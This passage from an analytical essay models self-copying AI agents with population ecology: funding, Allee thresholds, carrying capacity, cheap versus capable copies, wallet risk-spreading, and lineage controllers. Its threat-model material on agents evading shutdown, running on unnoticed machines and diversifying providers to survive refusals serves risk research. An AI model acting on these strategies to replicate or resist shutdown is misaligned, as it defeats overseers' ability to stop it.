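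An agent that rents a model has continuing costs, so it would probably need to raise money over time, even though free hosting is available for small servers. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents' attempts to earn it through prediction markets, gig work, job applications and newly issued cryptocurrency tokens. Many attempts fail and some succeed, but the essay warns that success is hard to tell from hype, because some people make their money by selling guides to making money with agents. Agents can work for much less than people can, so the essay predicts that more will succeed as models improve.

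Suppose customers spend $10,000 a day on the kind of work these agents can do, and a copy costs $20 a day to run. The market can then support at most 500 copies, or 250 if other suppliers win half of the spending. A shortage that raises the price of compute also affects copies that are already running, because each has to keep paying for it. Each type of agent has a break-even compute price, the highest price per unit of compute at which it still covers its costs, and it has to stop if the price rises above that. Crowding among renters of compute can therefore increase deaths as well as reduce births.

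Agents that rent servers also depend on companies that can cut them off. A host can close the server, a model provider can refuse the requests, and a payment company can freeze the funds. An agent could switch to another model or provider, and *Personality Self-Replicators* concludes that shutting such agents down could be anything from simple to very difficult. A refusal by one large provider could stop many copies on the same day whatever the total population, which would make it a density-independent cause of death. The same refusals would be density-dependent if companies looked for these agents only once there were enough of them to be a nuisance.

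The two methods can overlap. An agent that has copied a model to its own machine could let several other agents use it, each defined by its own small set of files. An agent can easily change its files by altering its instructions or adding to its history, so copying them readily produces the heritable differences that selection needs.

According to Air and colleagues, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, defined agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat in 2024. Researchers have since shown that agents can copy themselves. But nobody has measured the rates that determine whether copies could earn or take enough outside a test to replace their losses.

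### Growth without collaboration

Crawley and Tanaka's model shows how these rates would combine. In its simplest case, each copy tries on its own to establish others. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ the average number of copies that a success adds, τ the average time an attempt takes, and μ the share of existing copies lost during that time. Then

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

This is the equation for exponential growth, with r equal to (κq − μ)/τ. The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if it is smaller. For example, if a success adds one copy and a fifth of the copies stop running during each attempt, the success rate has to exceed 20% for the population to grow. At 10%, the population shrinks by a tenth per attempt, whatever its size.

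If the agents don't collaborate, the number of copies doesn't affect whether the population grows. Testing a single agent would therefore be enough to tell whether the population would grow, provided the test measured the agent's success rate under realistic conditions.

### Growth with collaboration

Collaboration changes this because a large group may succeed where a single agent fails. In Crawley and Tanaka's second case, all N copies work on one joint attempt, which succeeds with a chance p(N) that depends on the size of the group. A success adds κ copies for each existing one, so that

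τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

To work out p(N), they treat an attempt as a search through many possible sequences of actions. If each step offers B options on average, searching one step deeper multiplies the work by about B. They assume that each additional step of depth solves the same fraction of the attempts that would otherwise have failed. They also assume that a group's useful work is proportional to its size, because its members explore different sequences and pool what they find. Together these assumptions give

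1 − p(N) = (1 − p₀)(N₀/N)^β

Here p₀ is the measured success rate of a group of N₀ agents, and β, the collaboration gain, is how quickly the chance of failure falls as the group grows.

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time, and the population needs a success rate of 20% to replace its losses. β is 0.035, so each doubling of the group multiplies the chance of failure by 0.976. A group of 32 succeeds 12% of the time, and the success rate reaches 20% after nearly five doublings, at about 463 agents. A population below that size shrinks and one above it grows, even though the individual agents are equally capable in both.

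Ecologists call such a population size an Allee threshold, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. In the example, R0, the average number of agents that replace each agent, is 0.5 when there are 16 agents and 1 when there are 463. It would be 5 if the joint attempts always succeeded.

The result means that 1,000 agents might sustain a population even if a laboratory's safety tests show that 16 of the same agents cannot. Crawley and Tanaka therefore propose that developers increase the number of agents gradually in controlled settings, measure how success changes, and re-estimate the threshold for each new model.

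### How much the threshold depends on the assumptions

The figure of 463 is an example, not an estimate for any existing system, and modest changes in the inputs alter it substantially. If the group of 16 succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, the threshold would fall to about 90.

The collaboration gain, β, matters as much. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a test of whether agents can produce a working exploit for a known software flaw, β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning each agent did. With the other values in the example unchanged, the threshold would be about 1,800 agents at a β of 0.025 and 90 at 0.069. On a test of difficult web searches, β was higher, from 0.113 to 0.328.

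These fits are weak evidence. Each used only three group sizes, OpenAI did not report the number of trials or the error, and neither test asked agents to establish further agents. OpenAI has also run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, far more than the 16 in its published tests on security tasks. Crawley and Tanaka use the fits only to check that their formula does not contradict the data. They also cite work in which the pass rate on software tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. Their formula gives the same pattern near the tested group size.

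They tried other assumptions about how useful work grows with the group:

| How useful work changes as the group grows | Population sizes that grow |
|---|---|
| in proportion to the number of agents | above 463 |
| more slowly, as the number of agents to the power 0.72 | above 1,714 |
| levels off once the group is well past 1,500 | above 550 |
| peaks at 1,500 agents and then falls, because agents get in each other's way | between 761 and 2,610 |

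If work levels off or falls and the collaboration gain is too low, a population of any size will fail to grow. Growth requires a gain of at least about 0.026 if work levels off and 0.033 if it falls, slightly below the 0.035 in the example.

The threshold also depends on the assumption that a success adds copies in proportion to the existing population. This is reasonable if every agent can use the access gained by a joint success. But a success might instead make room for a fixed 1,000 new agents, for instance by yielding one pool of computing time. If a fifth of the agents are lost per attempt, a group of 16 would then gain an average of 100 agents per attempt and lose about three. The Allee threshold disappears, and the population grows from a small start until it levels off at about 1,100.

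The average can mislead here too, because the whole population shares the outcome of each joint attempt. In the example, suppose that a success adds one copy per existing copy, and that a fifth of the existing copies are lost whether or not the attempt succeeds. At the threshold, the population has a 20% chance of growing by 80% and an 80% chance of shrinking by 20%, so the average change is zero. But in a typical run of five attempts, with one success and four failures, the population falls by about a quarter. A typical population holds its numbers only when the success rate reaches 27.5%, which takes about 7,800 agents. If each attempt added and removed only a tenth as many copies, about 600 agents would be enough. As with the good and bad years discussed earlier, a population somewhat above the threshold could still easily die out.

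### When places to run are scarce

Crawley and Tanaka's main model has no upper limit on the population because κ is constant. They say κ should depend on population size if compute, credentials or agents to recruit become scarce.

What follows is an illustration of that extension, not a result of theirs. Suppose that there are M places to run, and that new copies look for places at random and fail if they find one occupied. The share of places still free is 1 − N/M, so

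τ dN/dt = N(κp(N)(1 − N/M) − μ)

Simulations commonly multiply births by a term that falls as the population grows. In *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (2026), for example, the birth rate in a simulated society of agents is a fertility rate multiplied by 1 − N/K, where N is the population size and K is the carrying capacity.

The next table uses Crawley and Tanaka's values with 100,000 places and the same assumption that a success adds one copy per existing copy while a fifth are lost.

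| Copies running | Chance that the joint attempt succeeds | Average growth per attempt, no scarcity | Average growth per attempt, 100,000 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −10% | −10% |
| 100 | 16% | −4.4% | −4.4% |
| 480 | 20% | +0.1% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22% | +2.1% | +1.9% |
| 10,000 | 28% | +8.2% | +5.3% |
| 36,000 | 31% | +11.3% | 0 |
| 60,000 | 33% | +12.5% | −7.0% |

The population now shrinks when it has fewer than about 480 copies, grows between 480 and about 36,000, and shrinks above that. The carrying capacity, K, is therefore about 36,000, although there are 100,000 places. Nearly two thirds of the places stay empty because agents keep losing them and new copies don't fill them fast enough.

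Unlike in the logistic equation, growth per individual rises with the population until there are about 8,300 copies, because each additional agent helps the group more than it crowds it. Beyond that point, the shortage of places outweighs the benefit of collaboration, and growth per individual falls.

With fewer places, the floor rises and the ceiling falls until they meet.

| Places to run (M) | The population shrinks below | The population levels off at |
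|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | any size | none |
| 15,000 | 640 | 3,050 |
| 20,000 | 570 | 4,800 |
| 100,000 | 480 | 36,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 465 | 462,000 |

If there are fewer than about 10,300 places, a population of any size shrinks, because a group large enough to succeed often would also be large enough to run short of places.

The share of copies lost matters as much as the number of places. With 100,000 places, if the share lost per attempt rises from 20% to 25%, the floor rises from 480 to about 4,700 and the ceiling falls from 36,000 to about 13,500. At 26%, no population can sustain itself. People can therefore lower K without removing any places by shutting down copies at a steady rate, just as a harsh climate lowers K for insects. If there is an Allee threshold, they also don't need to find every copy, because a population pushed below the floor tends to die out by itself. Shutting down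 only some copies would not be enough if the agents multiplied well on their own or if people kept starting new groups.

### A ceiling that rises with world compute

For agents that need computing power, the carrying capacity isn't constant, because companies keep adding chips. The global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is still growing 2.5-fold a year, or doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

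The number of agents that this hardware can serve may be growing faster than its computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold on an index that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. Models are improving too, and Epoch AI expects smaller, cheaper models to match today's best ones quickly. Either trend would increase the number of capable copies a given chip can run.

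If the number of places in the illustration triples from 100,000 to 300,000, K rises from 36,000 to about 125,000. A population that had stopped growing would start growing again, without any change in the agents. If the number of places triples from 5,000 to 15,000, a group of 1,000 agents can grow where no population could survive before.

A rising ceiling also delays crowding, because crowding depends on the share of places in use, and that share grows only if the population grows faster than the number of places. In an invented example where agents don't collaborate, a population follows the logistic equation and multiplies ninefold a year when uncrowded. If it starts with a thousandth of the places, it fills a tenth of them after about 2.1 years if the number of places is constant, and after about 4.4 years if the number of places triples every year.

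In this example the population never fills more than half of the places. In general, if r is the population's growth rate without crowding and g is the growth rate of the number of places, the share of places in use settles at 1 − g/r. Growth in the number of places has the same effect on this share as an additional death rate of g at every density. As long as that growth continues, the population stays at a lower density, which favors types that multiply quickly when places are free.

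How much the growth of world compute matters depends on how fast the agents multiply. If the number of places for agents triples each year, a population that can only double each year would occupy an ever smaller share of them and never become crowded. A population that could double every week would fill about 97% of the places, so the growth of compute would hardly delay crowding. Nobody has observed a self-sustaining population of AI agents, so nobody knows which case is more realistic.

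New chips aren't necessarily available to self-copying agents. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the industry as a whole, according to Epoch AI. If buyers with half of the world's compute quadruple what they hold while the total triples, the compute left for everyone else only doubles.

More hardware also doesn't proportionally raise the limit on agents that are short of money. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If rental prices follow, each year a population with a fixed income could afford 49% more compute, while the world's total stock tripled. The population's ceiling would double about every 1.7 years, or sooner if its earnings also grew or its models became cheaper to run. Agents that rent a model could therefore become crowded while much of the world's new hardware was more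 than they could afford.

The growth of compute has already slowed. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they aren't statistically significant. Agents couldn't raise the ceiling quickly by paying for more hardware, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. If the growth of compute fell from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the population that multiplies ninefold when uncrowded would fill about four fifths of the places instead of half.

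## Which limits favour many cheap copies, and which favour few capable ones?

Whether many cheap copies or a few capable ones do better depends on what runs short first. If agents buy compute at a market price, the type that earns the most per unit of compute wins, which could be either. If paying work runs short, the type with the lowest cost per successful result wins, and the cost of checking results largely determines which type that is. If places to run are short, a type can win by sending out more copies or by competing better for each place.

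In this section, a cheap agent is one that uses little compute and often fails, and a capable agent is one that uses more compute and fails less often. The figures in all the worked examples are invented.

### Compute at a market price

An agent's break-even compute price is its hourly income, minus any non-compute costs, divided by the units of compute it uses per hour. If neither has other costs, a cheap agent that uses 1 unit and earns $1.50 an hour breaks even at $1.50 per unit, while a capable one that uses 8 units and earns $16 an hour breaks even at $2.

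When the two types compete for 8,000 units of compute, both make money while a unit costs less than $1.50. Both can then pay for more copies, and their demand pushes up the price. Above $1.50, every cheap copy loses money and eventually stops. The capable type keeps growing until the price reaches $2, when it has 1,000 copies and the cheap type has none. On its own, the cheap type would have had 8,000 copies.

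If the capable agent earned only $10 an hour, it would break even at $1.25 and the cheap type would win. An agent that uses eight times the compute has to earn more than eight times as much to win.

The speed of copying doesn't affect this outcome. Suppose a cheap copy costs $12 to start and a capable one costs $240, and every copy spends its whole profit on starting others. For the table, suppose also that a type making losses shrinks at the rate its losses use up its starting money.

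| Price per unit of compute | Growth of cheap type, per hour | Growth of capable type, per hour | Type that gains share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 11.7% | 6.3% | cheap |
| $0.50 | 8.3% | 5.0% | cheap |
| $1.17 | 2.8% | 2.8% | neither |
| $1.50 | 0 | 1.7% | capable |
| $2.00 | −4.2% | 0 | capable |

When compute costs 10 cents a unit, the cheap type doubles about every six hours and the capable type about every eleven. The cheap type therefore dominates early on, but it later disappears. The two types' growth lines cross as the price of compute rises, just as those of Roughgarden's high-r and high-K types cross as the number of individuals rises. The capable type wins by bidding the price up to a level its rival can't pay, much as Tilman's winning microbe reduces the food to a level its rival can't live on.

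Steady losses can reverse the result by favouring the type that is cheaper to replace. If people shut down a random 1% of all copies every hour, each type has to pay for replacements, and the highest price it can afford falls to $1.38 for the cheap type and $1.70 for the capable one. At 4% an hour, these prices fall to $1.02 and $0.80, so the cheap type wins. The switch comes at 2.8% an hour, the growth rate at which the two lines cross.

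The example also assumes that the agents' demand sets the price of compute. Other customers use most of the world's compute, and while the agents are a small part of the market, they pay what everyone else pays. If that price is $1, both types grow, and the cheap one gains share until the agents' own demand begins to affect the price. At $1.60 only the capable type can survive, and at $2.50 neither can. So the price could keep out one or both types before there are enough agents to crowd one another.

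### How much compute should each copy use?

The two agents above had fixed sizes, but a lineage might be able to choose how much compute to give each copy. Let c be the units of compute a copy uses. Suppose it earns 10√c dollars an hour, so that four times the compute doubles its earnings, and pays a fixed cost of F dollars an hour for things that every copy needs whatever its size, such as a server and an account. Its income per unit of compute is then

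(10√c − F)/c

This is also the copy's break-even compute price. It is highest when c = (F/5)², where it equals 25/F.

| Compute per copy (c) | Income per unit if F = $10 | Income per unit if F = $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | −$10.00 |
| 2 | $2.07 | −$2.93 |
| 4 | $2.50 | $0 |
| 8 | $2.29 | $1.04 |
| 16 | $1.88 | $1.25 |
| 32 | $1.46 | $1.14 |

With a fixed cost of $10, the best copy uses 4 units of compute, so 1,600 units support 400 copies. With a fixed cost of $20, the best copy uses 16 units, so the same compute supports 100. Without any fixed cost, the smallest possible copies would earn the most per unit of compute.

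Any cost that falls on each copy, such as an identity check or a deposit, therefore favours fewer, larger copies. A tax on compute does not, because it reduces income per unit of compute by the same amount at every size and so leaves the ranking unchanged. In the earlier example with the less successful capable agent, which earned $10 an hour, a fixed cost of 29 cents an hour per copy would cancel the cheap type's advantage.

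The result depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra compute falls off. If income rose with c to the power 0.8 instead of 0.5, the best size at a fixed cost of $10 would be about 7.5 units. If income rose in direct proportion to c, a larger copy would always earn more per unit than a smaller one, so there would be no best size.

In this model, large copies can be the r-selected type and small ones the K-selected type. With the same $10 fixed cost and compute at 50 cents a unit, a copy that uses 100 units makes a profit of $40 an hour, and a copy that uses 4 units makes $8. If both cost the same to start, the large type multiplies five times as fast. But it breaks even at 90 cents a unit, while the small type can pay up to $2.50. The large type therefore does best when compute is plentiful and the small type when it is scarce, the reverse of the body size row in Pianka's table. The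 large type resembles MacArthur and Wilson's wasteful harvesters.

If the cost of starting a copy rises in proportion to its size, the 4-unit copy multiplies fastest at every price, so crowding does not change which size is favoured. To predict whether scarcity will change the size of agents, we therefore need to know the cost of starting a copy as well as the cost of running one.

### Copying until there is no profit left

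The economist Robin Hanson described the same competition in terms of wages in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He imagined that engineers could model individual human brains in software, which he called uploads, before they knew how to design an artificial intelligence from scratch. An upload would behave like the person it came from, and a computer could copy it quickly and cheaply without repeating that person's childhood or training.

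His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She considers whether a copy of herself could earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, she might agree to a copy that starts in debt for its hardware, because it could repay the loan. She, or anyone else who reasons this way, keeps making copies until the wage falls to the minimum she would accept.

Hanson argues that even if most uploads refused to copy themselves on these terms, a few willing ones would be enough to bring the wage close to the lowest that any of them would work for. Many of the original lawyers would lose their jobs even as the total number of lawyers rose, and a large fraction of those working would be copies of the same person. He thinks copying would stop when either almost no capable upload thinks further copies are worth making at the prevailing wage, or a lower income would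 cut productivity so much that a copy could no longer support itself.

The speed of copying again has little effect on the end point. Hanson (1998) wrote in a mailing-list message, *Re: overpopulation - more*, that the outcome is insensitive to the possible rate of population growth as long as that rate is high enough. A post on Econlib, an economics website, quotes a later version of his argument, in which competition drives wages down to nearly the full cost of the hardware that runs the copies. The post calls Malthus's model, in which population growth holds people at subsistence, a colossal failure for biological humans, but argues that it would work for minds that can be copied like software.

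For an AI agent, this minimum wage would be the cost of staying in operation. The agents in the market example also end up with no profit, because the price of compute rises to match their income. In Hanson's case, the agents' income falls to match their costs. Both changes can happen at once.

Hanson expects selection to favour the lineages that get the best long-term return on their money, whether they spend it on copies or on skills, rather than the most eager copiers. Uploads lose ground if they copy themselves too rarely. Those that "go wild in copying" become numerous at first and then fall behind in both wealth and population, just as the cheap type above rose and then disappeared.

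He also argues that falling wages make workers cheap relative to their tools, so each upload would work with fewer computer aids. This would favour many poorly equipped copies. But he notes that a large family of copies would think less diversely, which is a handicap in creative work. In trades such as contract law, uniform workers might build a reputation more easily.

The argument is fairly strong where many suppliers can copy freely and sell the same service. But self-copying agents, unlike Hanson's uploads, would also compete with companies that run their own AI models. Such a company avoids paying another firm's profit margin, so an agent that rents the model may be unable to match its price. In those lines of work, the wage could fall below the agents' costs before they had multiplied.

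### Limited paying work

Suppose next that compute is plentiful but customers want only 10,000 results a day. They pay only for correct results and buy from the cheapest supplier. A cheap agent spends $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, so a success takes five attempts on average and costs $0.50. A capable agent spends $0.80 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, so a success costs $0.89. Competition pushes the price of a result below $0.89, so the capable agent can no longer cover its costs.

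If each attempt takes an hour, about 2,080 cheap copies can do all the work, compared with about 460 capable ones.

So far the example has left out the work of checking whether an attempt succeeded. Often a person or another program has to check each result, including the failures. The cheap agent then needs five checks for every success, and the capable agent needs just over one.

| Cost of checking each attempt | Cost per success, cheap agent | Cost per success, capable agent |
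|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.50 | $0.89 |
| $0.05 | $0.75 | $0.94 |
| $0.10 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| $0.20 | $1.50 | $1.11 |

The capable agent does better once checking costs more than 10 cents per attempt. Even if checking is free, it also does better when each failure costs more than 10 cents, for instance because the customer demands compensation.

The price of compute matters too. If it doubles while checking stays at $0.20, both agents cost $2 per success. If it halves, the cheap agent costs $1.25 per success and the capable agent $0.67. Cheaper compute can therefore favour the agent that uses more of it, because checking becomes a larger part of the total cost. This could matter if hardware keeps getting cheaper while people still do the checking.

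The calculation also assumes that the chance of success stays the same after a failure, but an agent may fail a task because it can't do it at all. Suppose the cheap agent can never do 60% of the tasks and succeeds half the time on the others. It still succeeds on 20% of first attempts, but its success rate falls with each retry because a growing share of the remaining tasks is impossible for it. If checking is free, the first round of attempts costs $0.50 per success, the second $0.80 and the third $1.40.

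An agent that can use both models does better than one that uses either alone. It could try the cheap model twice on each task, then pass the unsolved tasks to the capable one. If the capable model succeeds on 90% of every kind of task, this costs about $0.80 per success, compared with $0.89 for the capable model alone, and completes 93% of the tasks. The two types could also survive as specialists, with the cheap type doing the easy tasks and the capable type the hard ones.

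### Limited places to run

Some copies would pay neither rent nor fees, for instance if they ran their own models on machines whose owners hadn't noticed them. Finding and keeping a machine would matter more to them than income. If a running copy keeps its machine until it is shut down, new copies have to compete for vacant machines, as in the nest-site lottery.

Suppose each cheap copy sends out 10 new copies a week and each capable copy sends out 2. When several new copies reach the same vacancy, each one's chance of getting it depends on its contest strength, which is 1 for the cheap type and 4 for the capable type. If vacancies always attract many contenders, a type's success depends on the number of copies sent multiplied by their contest strength. The cheap type therefore wins, by 10 to 8. If the capable type's strength were 6, its product would be 12 and it would win.

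How long copies last matters as much. With a strength of 4, the capable type would also win if people shut down 10% of its copies a week and 20% of the cheap type's, because it would need only half as many new places to maintain its numbers. But in a half-empty habitat, most new copies arrive alone, so strength matters little. The cheap type spreads much faster there because it sends out five times as many copies.

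For an AI agent, contest strength might mean the ability to get past a login, pass a hosting company's customer checks or keep rivals off a machine. Nobody has measured it. It might also depend on age, because an agent can open a hundred new accounts quickly but can't give any of them two years of honest history. If hosts and customers deal only with established accounts, they favour long-lived copies over large numbers of new ones.

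Sending out many copies can also hurt every copy's chances. Suppose one attempt in a thousand alerts a security team, which then closes that way in for all copies. With 100 running copies, the cheap type would alert the team about once a week and the capable type about once every five weeks. If new ways in are hard to find, these more frequent alerts would put the cheap type at a disadvantage.

A small free server can run an agent that rents its model from a company, but it can't run a large model. In *Personality Self-Replicators*, the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax expects that uncontrolled agents able to run their own models will usually do better that way, because they are much harder to shut down. But eggsyntax also expects some niches to remain open only to agents that rent their models. Each kind would then have its own carrying capacity, and neither would have to replace the other.

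### A hundred poor copies or one rich one?

*Personality Self-Replicators*, posted in March 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, led to a brief exchange about r and K. One reader expected such agents to be "very r-selected" and to fill a niche and all the adjacent ones to carrying capacity as soon as it could support a few of them. In reply, eggsyntax asked whether this was because reproduction takes few resources, and suggested that the environment might support K-strategists as well, perhaps later, but added that their intuitions about reproductive strategies weren't very developed.

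The reader agreed that cheap reproduction was part of the reason. The other part was that current agents are bad at keeping control of their money. A parent with 1 ETH (the cryptocurrency ether) could give it all to one child, or give 0.01 ETH to each of 100 children. The reader estimated that 1 ETH would pay for about 500 million tokens of model use. If someone tricked a child into giving up its wallet, an only child could no longer run, but 99 of the 100 would keep running.

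Suppose a parent has 1 ETH to pass on, and each child has a 90% chance of losing its wallet. A single child survives 10% of the time. If the losses are independent, at least one of 100 children survives 99.997% of the time. The average amount left is 0.1 ETH whether one child gets all the money or 100 children split it, so splitting makes the lineage much less likely to die out but does not make it richer on average.

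The reader added the condition that a trick that empties one wallet must not work on the others. This is hard to meet when the copies use the same model and instructions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a single trick defeats every copy at once. If it doesn't, each copy still has an independent 80% chance of losing its wallet, so the overall risk to each remains 90%. The chance that at least one copy survives rises with the number of copies but never exceeds 50%.

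| Number of copies | Survival of the lineage, no shared failures | Survival of the lineage, 50% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 50% |

When copies tend to fail together, adding more identical ones beyond about ten helps little. A lineage could do better by making its copies differ, for instance by using different model providers, so that one provider's refusal would stop only some of them.

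Splitting the money also leaves each child less time to find an income. At 0.01 ETH each, a child has to support itself within about 5 million tokens. That is far more text than a model can consider at once, but an agent on a long task can use it up quickly because it usually sends its accumulated text to the model again at each step. At 100,000 tokens a step, 5 million tokens cover only 50 steps, although discounts for repeated text could stretch this several times further. If a child needed 20 million tokens to earn its first income, all 100 children would run out of money first, and the parent could fund at most 25 that lasted long enough.

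Spreading risk becomes more valuable when gambles are repeated. Suppose every wallet has an even chance each month of tripling or being emptied. A lineage that keeps everything in one wallet has only a one in 1,024 chance of having any money left after ten months. If it instead spreads its money evenly over 100 wallets at the start of each month, and their fates are independent, its money typically grows more than 50-fold. This requires the copies to cooperate in pooling and redistributing the money, or one of them to control it. Hanson similarly expects selection among uploads to favour those that treat the failure of one copy as a small loss, and that accept long odds when a copy might bring a large gain.

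The reader has a good argument for making several copies when failures are independent, but a weaker one for r-selection, because spreading risk can also help in a crowded population. If the agents fill every niche as quickly as the reader expects, the uncrowded period will be short. After that, the winner depends on income per unit of compute, cost per result or the contest for places. That fits eggsyntax's guess that K-strategists might come later, provided "K-strategist" means whichever type does best under the particular shortage, which may not be the larger one.

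The reader also warned against making replication harder for a while and then stopping before all the agents are gone. They compared this to antibiotic resistance, because the agents best able to withstand the measure would survive. The market example supports the related concern that steady shutdowns can favour cheap types that replace their losses quickly. But the antibiotic comparison may be too pessimistic if agents have to collaborate to replicate, because a population pushed below its Allee threshold would tend to die out anyway.

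The reader saw one benefit in clumsy early replicators. They could use up the easiest money before more capable ones arrive, which would slow the later ones' initial growth. This would not keep the later ones out if they could earn money where the early ones couldn't, or if they could run on less money.

### When size is not inherited

The examples so far have mostly treated being cheap or capable as a fixed trait that a copy inherits. This is reasonable for an agent that carries its own model from machine to machine, because changing the model means finding and moving another very large file. It is a poor assumption for an agent that consists of a few text files and rents its model, because, as a commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* notes, such an agent can switch models almost as easily as it can change its instructions. It could use a small model to sort its messages and a large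 one to write a contract.

Natural selection would then act on the rule the agent uses to choose a model, if that rule is among the instructions it passes on. An agent that tried the cheap model twice before paying for the capable one would outcompete an agent that always used the capable model, as in the example of limited work. Its descendants would be neither a cheap type nor a capable type. If the price of compute rose, they could change how much they used within minutes, while the same lineages remained the most common. A biologist would call this plasticity, meaning that the same inherited instructions produce different traits in different conditions.

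It is less clear how much of an agent's character survives a change of model. The *persona self replication experiment* (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to support a persona taken from online communities. The persona then directed its own replication onto an ordinary copy of GPT-4o, and finally onto Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The paper reports that both replications worked and that the original had difficulty telling the GPT-4o copy from itself. This suggests that a lineage can keep an identity when the underlying model changes. But an agent's recognition of its copy is weak evidence that the two would earn equally well, and earnings are what matter in a market.

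### One controller for many copies

A lineage can also behave more like a company that decides how many workers to employ than like a population of rivals. *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, a preprint by Vallier (2025) of the University of Toledo, is built around this idea. He defines a strategic replicator as a lasting lineage that pursues a goal, controls a budget of resources such as compute and money, and can start and retire short-lived copies. Some process must also move resources towards lineages that perform better, usually measured by their return on compute. The copies are like temporary workers, and selection acts on the lineages that deploy them.

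The amount of copying to expect depends on whether copies decide independently or one controller decides for all of them. Suppose copies earn $10 an hour each when there are few of them, every additional copy lowers everyone's income by one cent an hour, and running a copy costs $2 an hour. If copies decide independently, they multiply until there are 800 of them and none makes a profit. A single controller stops at 400, when each copy earns $6 an hour and the lineage makes $1,600 an hour after running costs.

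Similarly, Hanson expected some families of uploads to limit how many copies they made, because training an upload is expensive and copying it is cheap, so they would need to keep prices up to recover the cost of training. This restraint is fragile, because any other lineage with the same skills, or a copy that escapes the controller, can add copies until the profit is gone. A controlled lineage therefore stays small only as long as it has something its rivals can't copy.

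A controller can also use both cheap and capable copies. Vallier found that, in the long run, a lineage generally uses no more types than it has limiting resources. If compute is the only limit, the lineage puts everything into the type with the highest return on compute. If two resources are limiting, using two types can be best.

In an example of this result with invented figures, a lineage has 1,000 units of compute and 500 minutes of human checking per hour, and can choose among three types of copy.

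| Type | Compute used | Checking needed, minutes per hour | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | 1 unit | 2 | $2 |
| medium | 4 units | 2 | $5 |
| large | 8 units | 1 | $10 |

If checking were unlimited, the lineage would run 1,000 small copies and earn $2,000 an hour. With only 500 minutes of checking, small copies alone would leave most of the compute idle and earn $500. Large copies alone would run out of compute and earn $1,250. The best plan is 200 small copies and 100 large ones, which uses all the compute and checking and earns $1,400. It includes no medium copies, because the compute and checking they need would earn more if divided between the other two types.

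Vallier calls this kind of arrangement a barbell and expects it to consist of a few planning agents and many agents that carry out the plans. If so, a single lineage would run both cheap copies and capable ones, in proportions that shift with whichever resource is scarcest.

His work is a single-author theoretical preprint. According to a footnote in it, proof-checking software has fully verified two of the seven main results, including the one on the number of types. The other five rest on standard mathematical results that the software does not check. Errors in the verified proofs are therefore unlikely, but the verification can't show that real agents meet the proofs' assumptions.

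Two of those assumptions are doubtful for self-copying agents. The theory assumes new types are rare, so selection has time to sort out the existing ones. But the reader on LessWrong expects agents to routinely work out what would make them operate better and deploy copies with those changes. If new types appear faster than selection can remove the worse ones, many types could be present at any time.

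The theory also assumes that the earnings of different copies add up, which may not be true of collaborating agents. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a larger group succeeds more often than a smaller one, so the value of one more copy depends on how many are already running. A controller in that position might run many cheap copies even if each earned less per unit of compute on its own, provided the group as a whole earned more.

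## What do measured costs and returns say about more copies against better ones?

The worked examples in the last section used invented figures for what an extra copy adds, what a better model adds and what each costs. In 2025 and 2026 researchers measured parts of all three, mostly in agents that people had started and paid for. None measured what autonomous agents earn after paying for compute, so the evidence is much better on costs than on incomes.

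### A thousand agents on one task

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of up to 1,024 agents at Microsoft Research. Every agent ran the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each group received a finished program that it could run but not read, and had six hours to write new code that behaved the same way. No agent was in charge, so the agents chose their own parts of the job, posted their findings on a shared board and merged their code. Hidden tests then scored the result.

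The researchers used the five hardest programs in a set of 200. The largest group worked on only one of the five, the document converter pandoc.

| Programs | Increase in agents | Share of tests passed | Gain per doubling of agents, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| average of five | 1 to 8 | 19.3% to 20.7% | 0.5 |
| average of five | 8 to 32 | 20.7% to 26.5% | 2.9 |
| average of five | 32 to 128 | 26.5% to 28.8% | 1.1 |
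| pandoc | 1 to 128 | 33.9% to 50.9% | 2.4 |
| pandoc | 128 to 1,024 | 50.9% to 55.1% | 1.4 |

Crawley and Tanaka cited these results as rising with the logarithm of the number of agents, which would mean that every doubling adds the same number of points. This is roughly right, but the gains in the last column are uneven. On pandoc, the gain per doubling fell by almost half above 128 agents. Part of the fall may be because the researchers started the agents one at a time, so the last of the 1,024 began about an hour and 45 minutes into the six hours.

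The pandoc scores correspond to a collaboration gain of about 0.056 in Crawley and Tanaka's formula, and the five-program averages to about 0.026. Both gains are within the range Crawley and Tanaka fitted to security tests, although rebuilding a program is a different task from establishing new copies.

Extra agents did more for speed than for the final score. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests by the 30-minute check, 32 agents by the 60-minute check and 8 agents by the 90-minute check. A single agent had not reached 30% after two hours. Allowing for the staggered start, the three groups had used roughly 15, 28 and 12 hours of agent time, so the largest group got there three times as fast as the smallest for about the same amount of work. Over the full six hours, however, 128 agents used about 700 hours of agent time to score 17 points more than one agent did in six. (Agent time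 is only a rough stand-in for cost, because Zhan and colleagues report neither tokens nor money.)

### When several agents beat one

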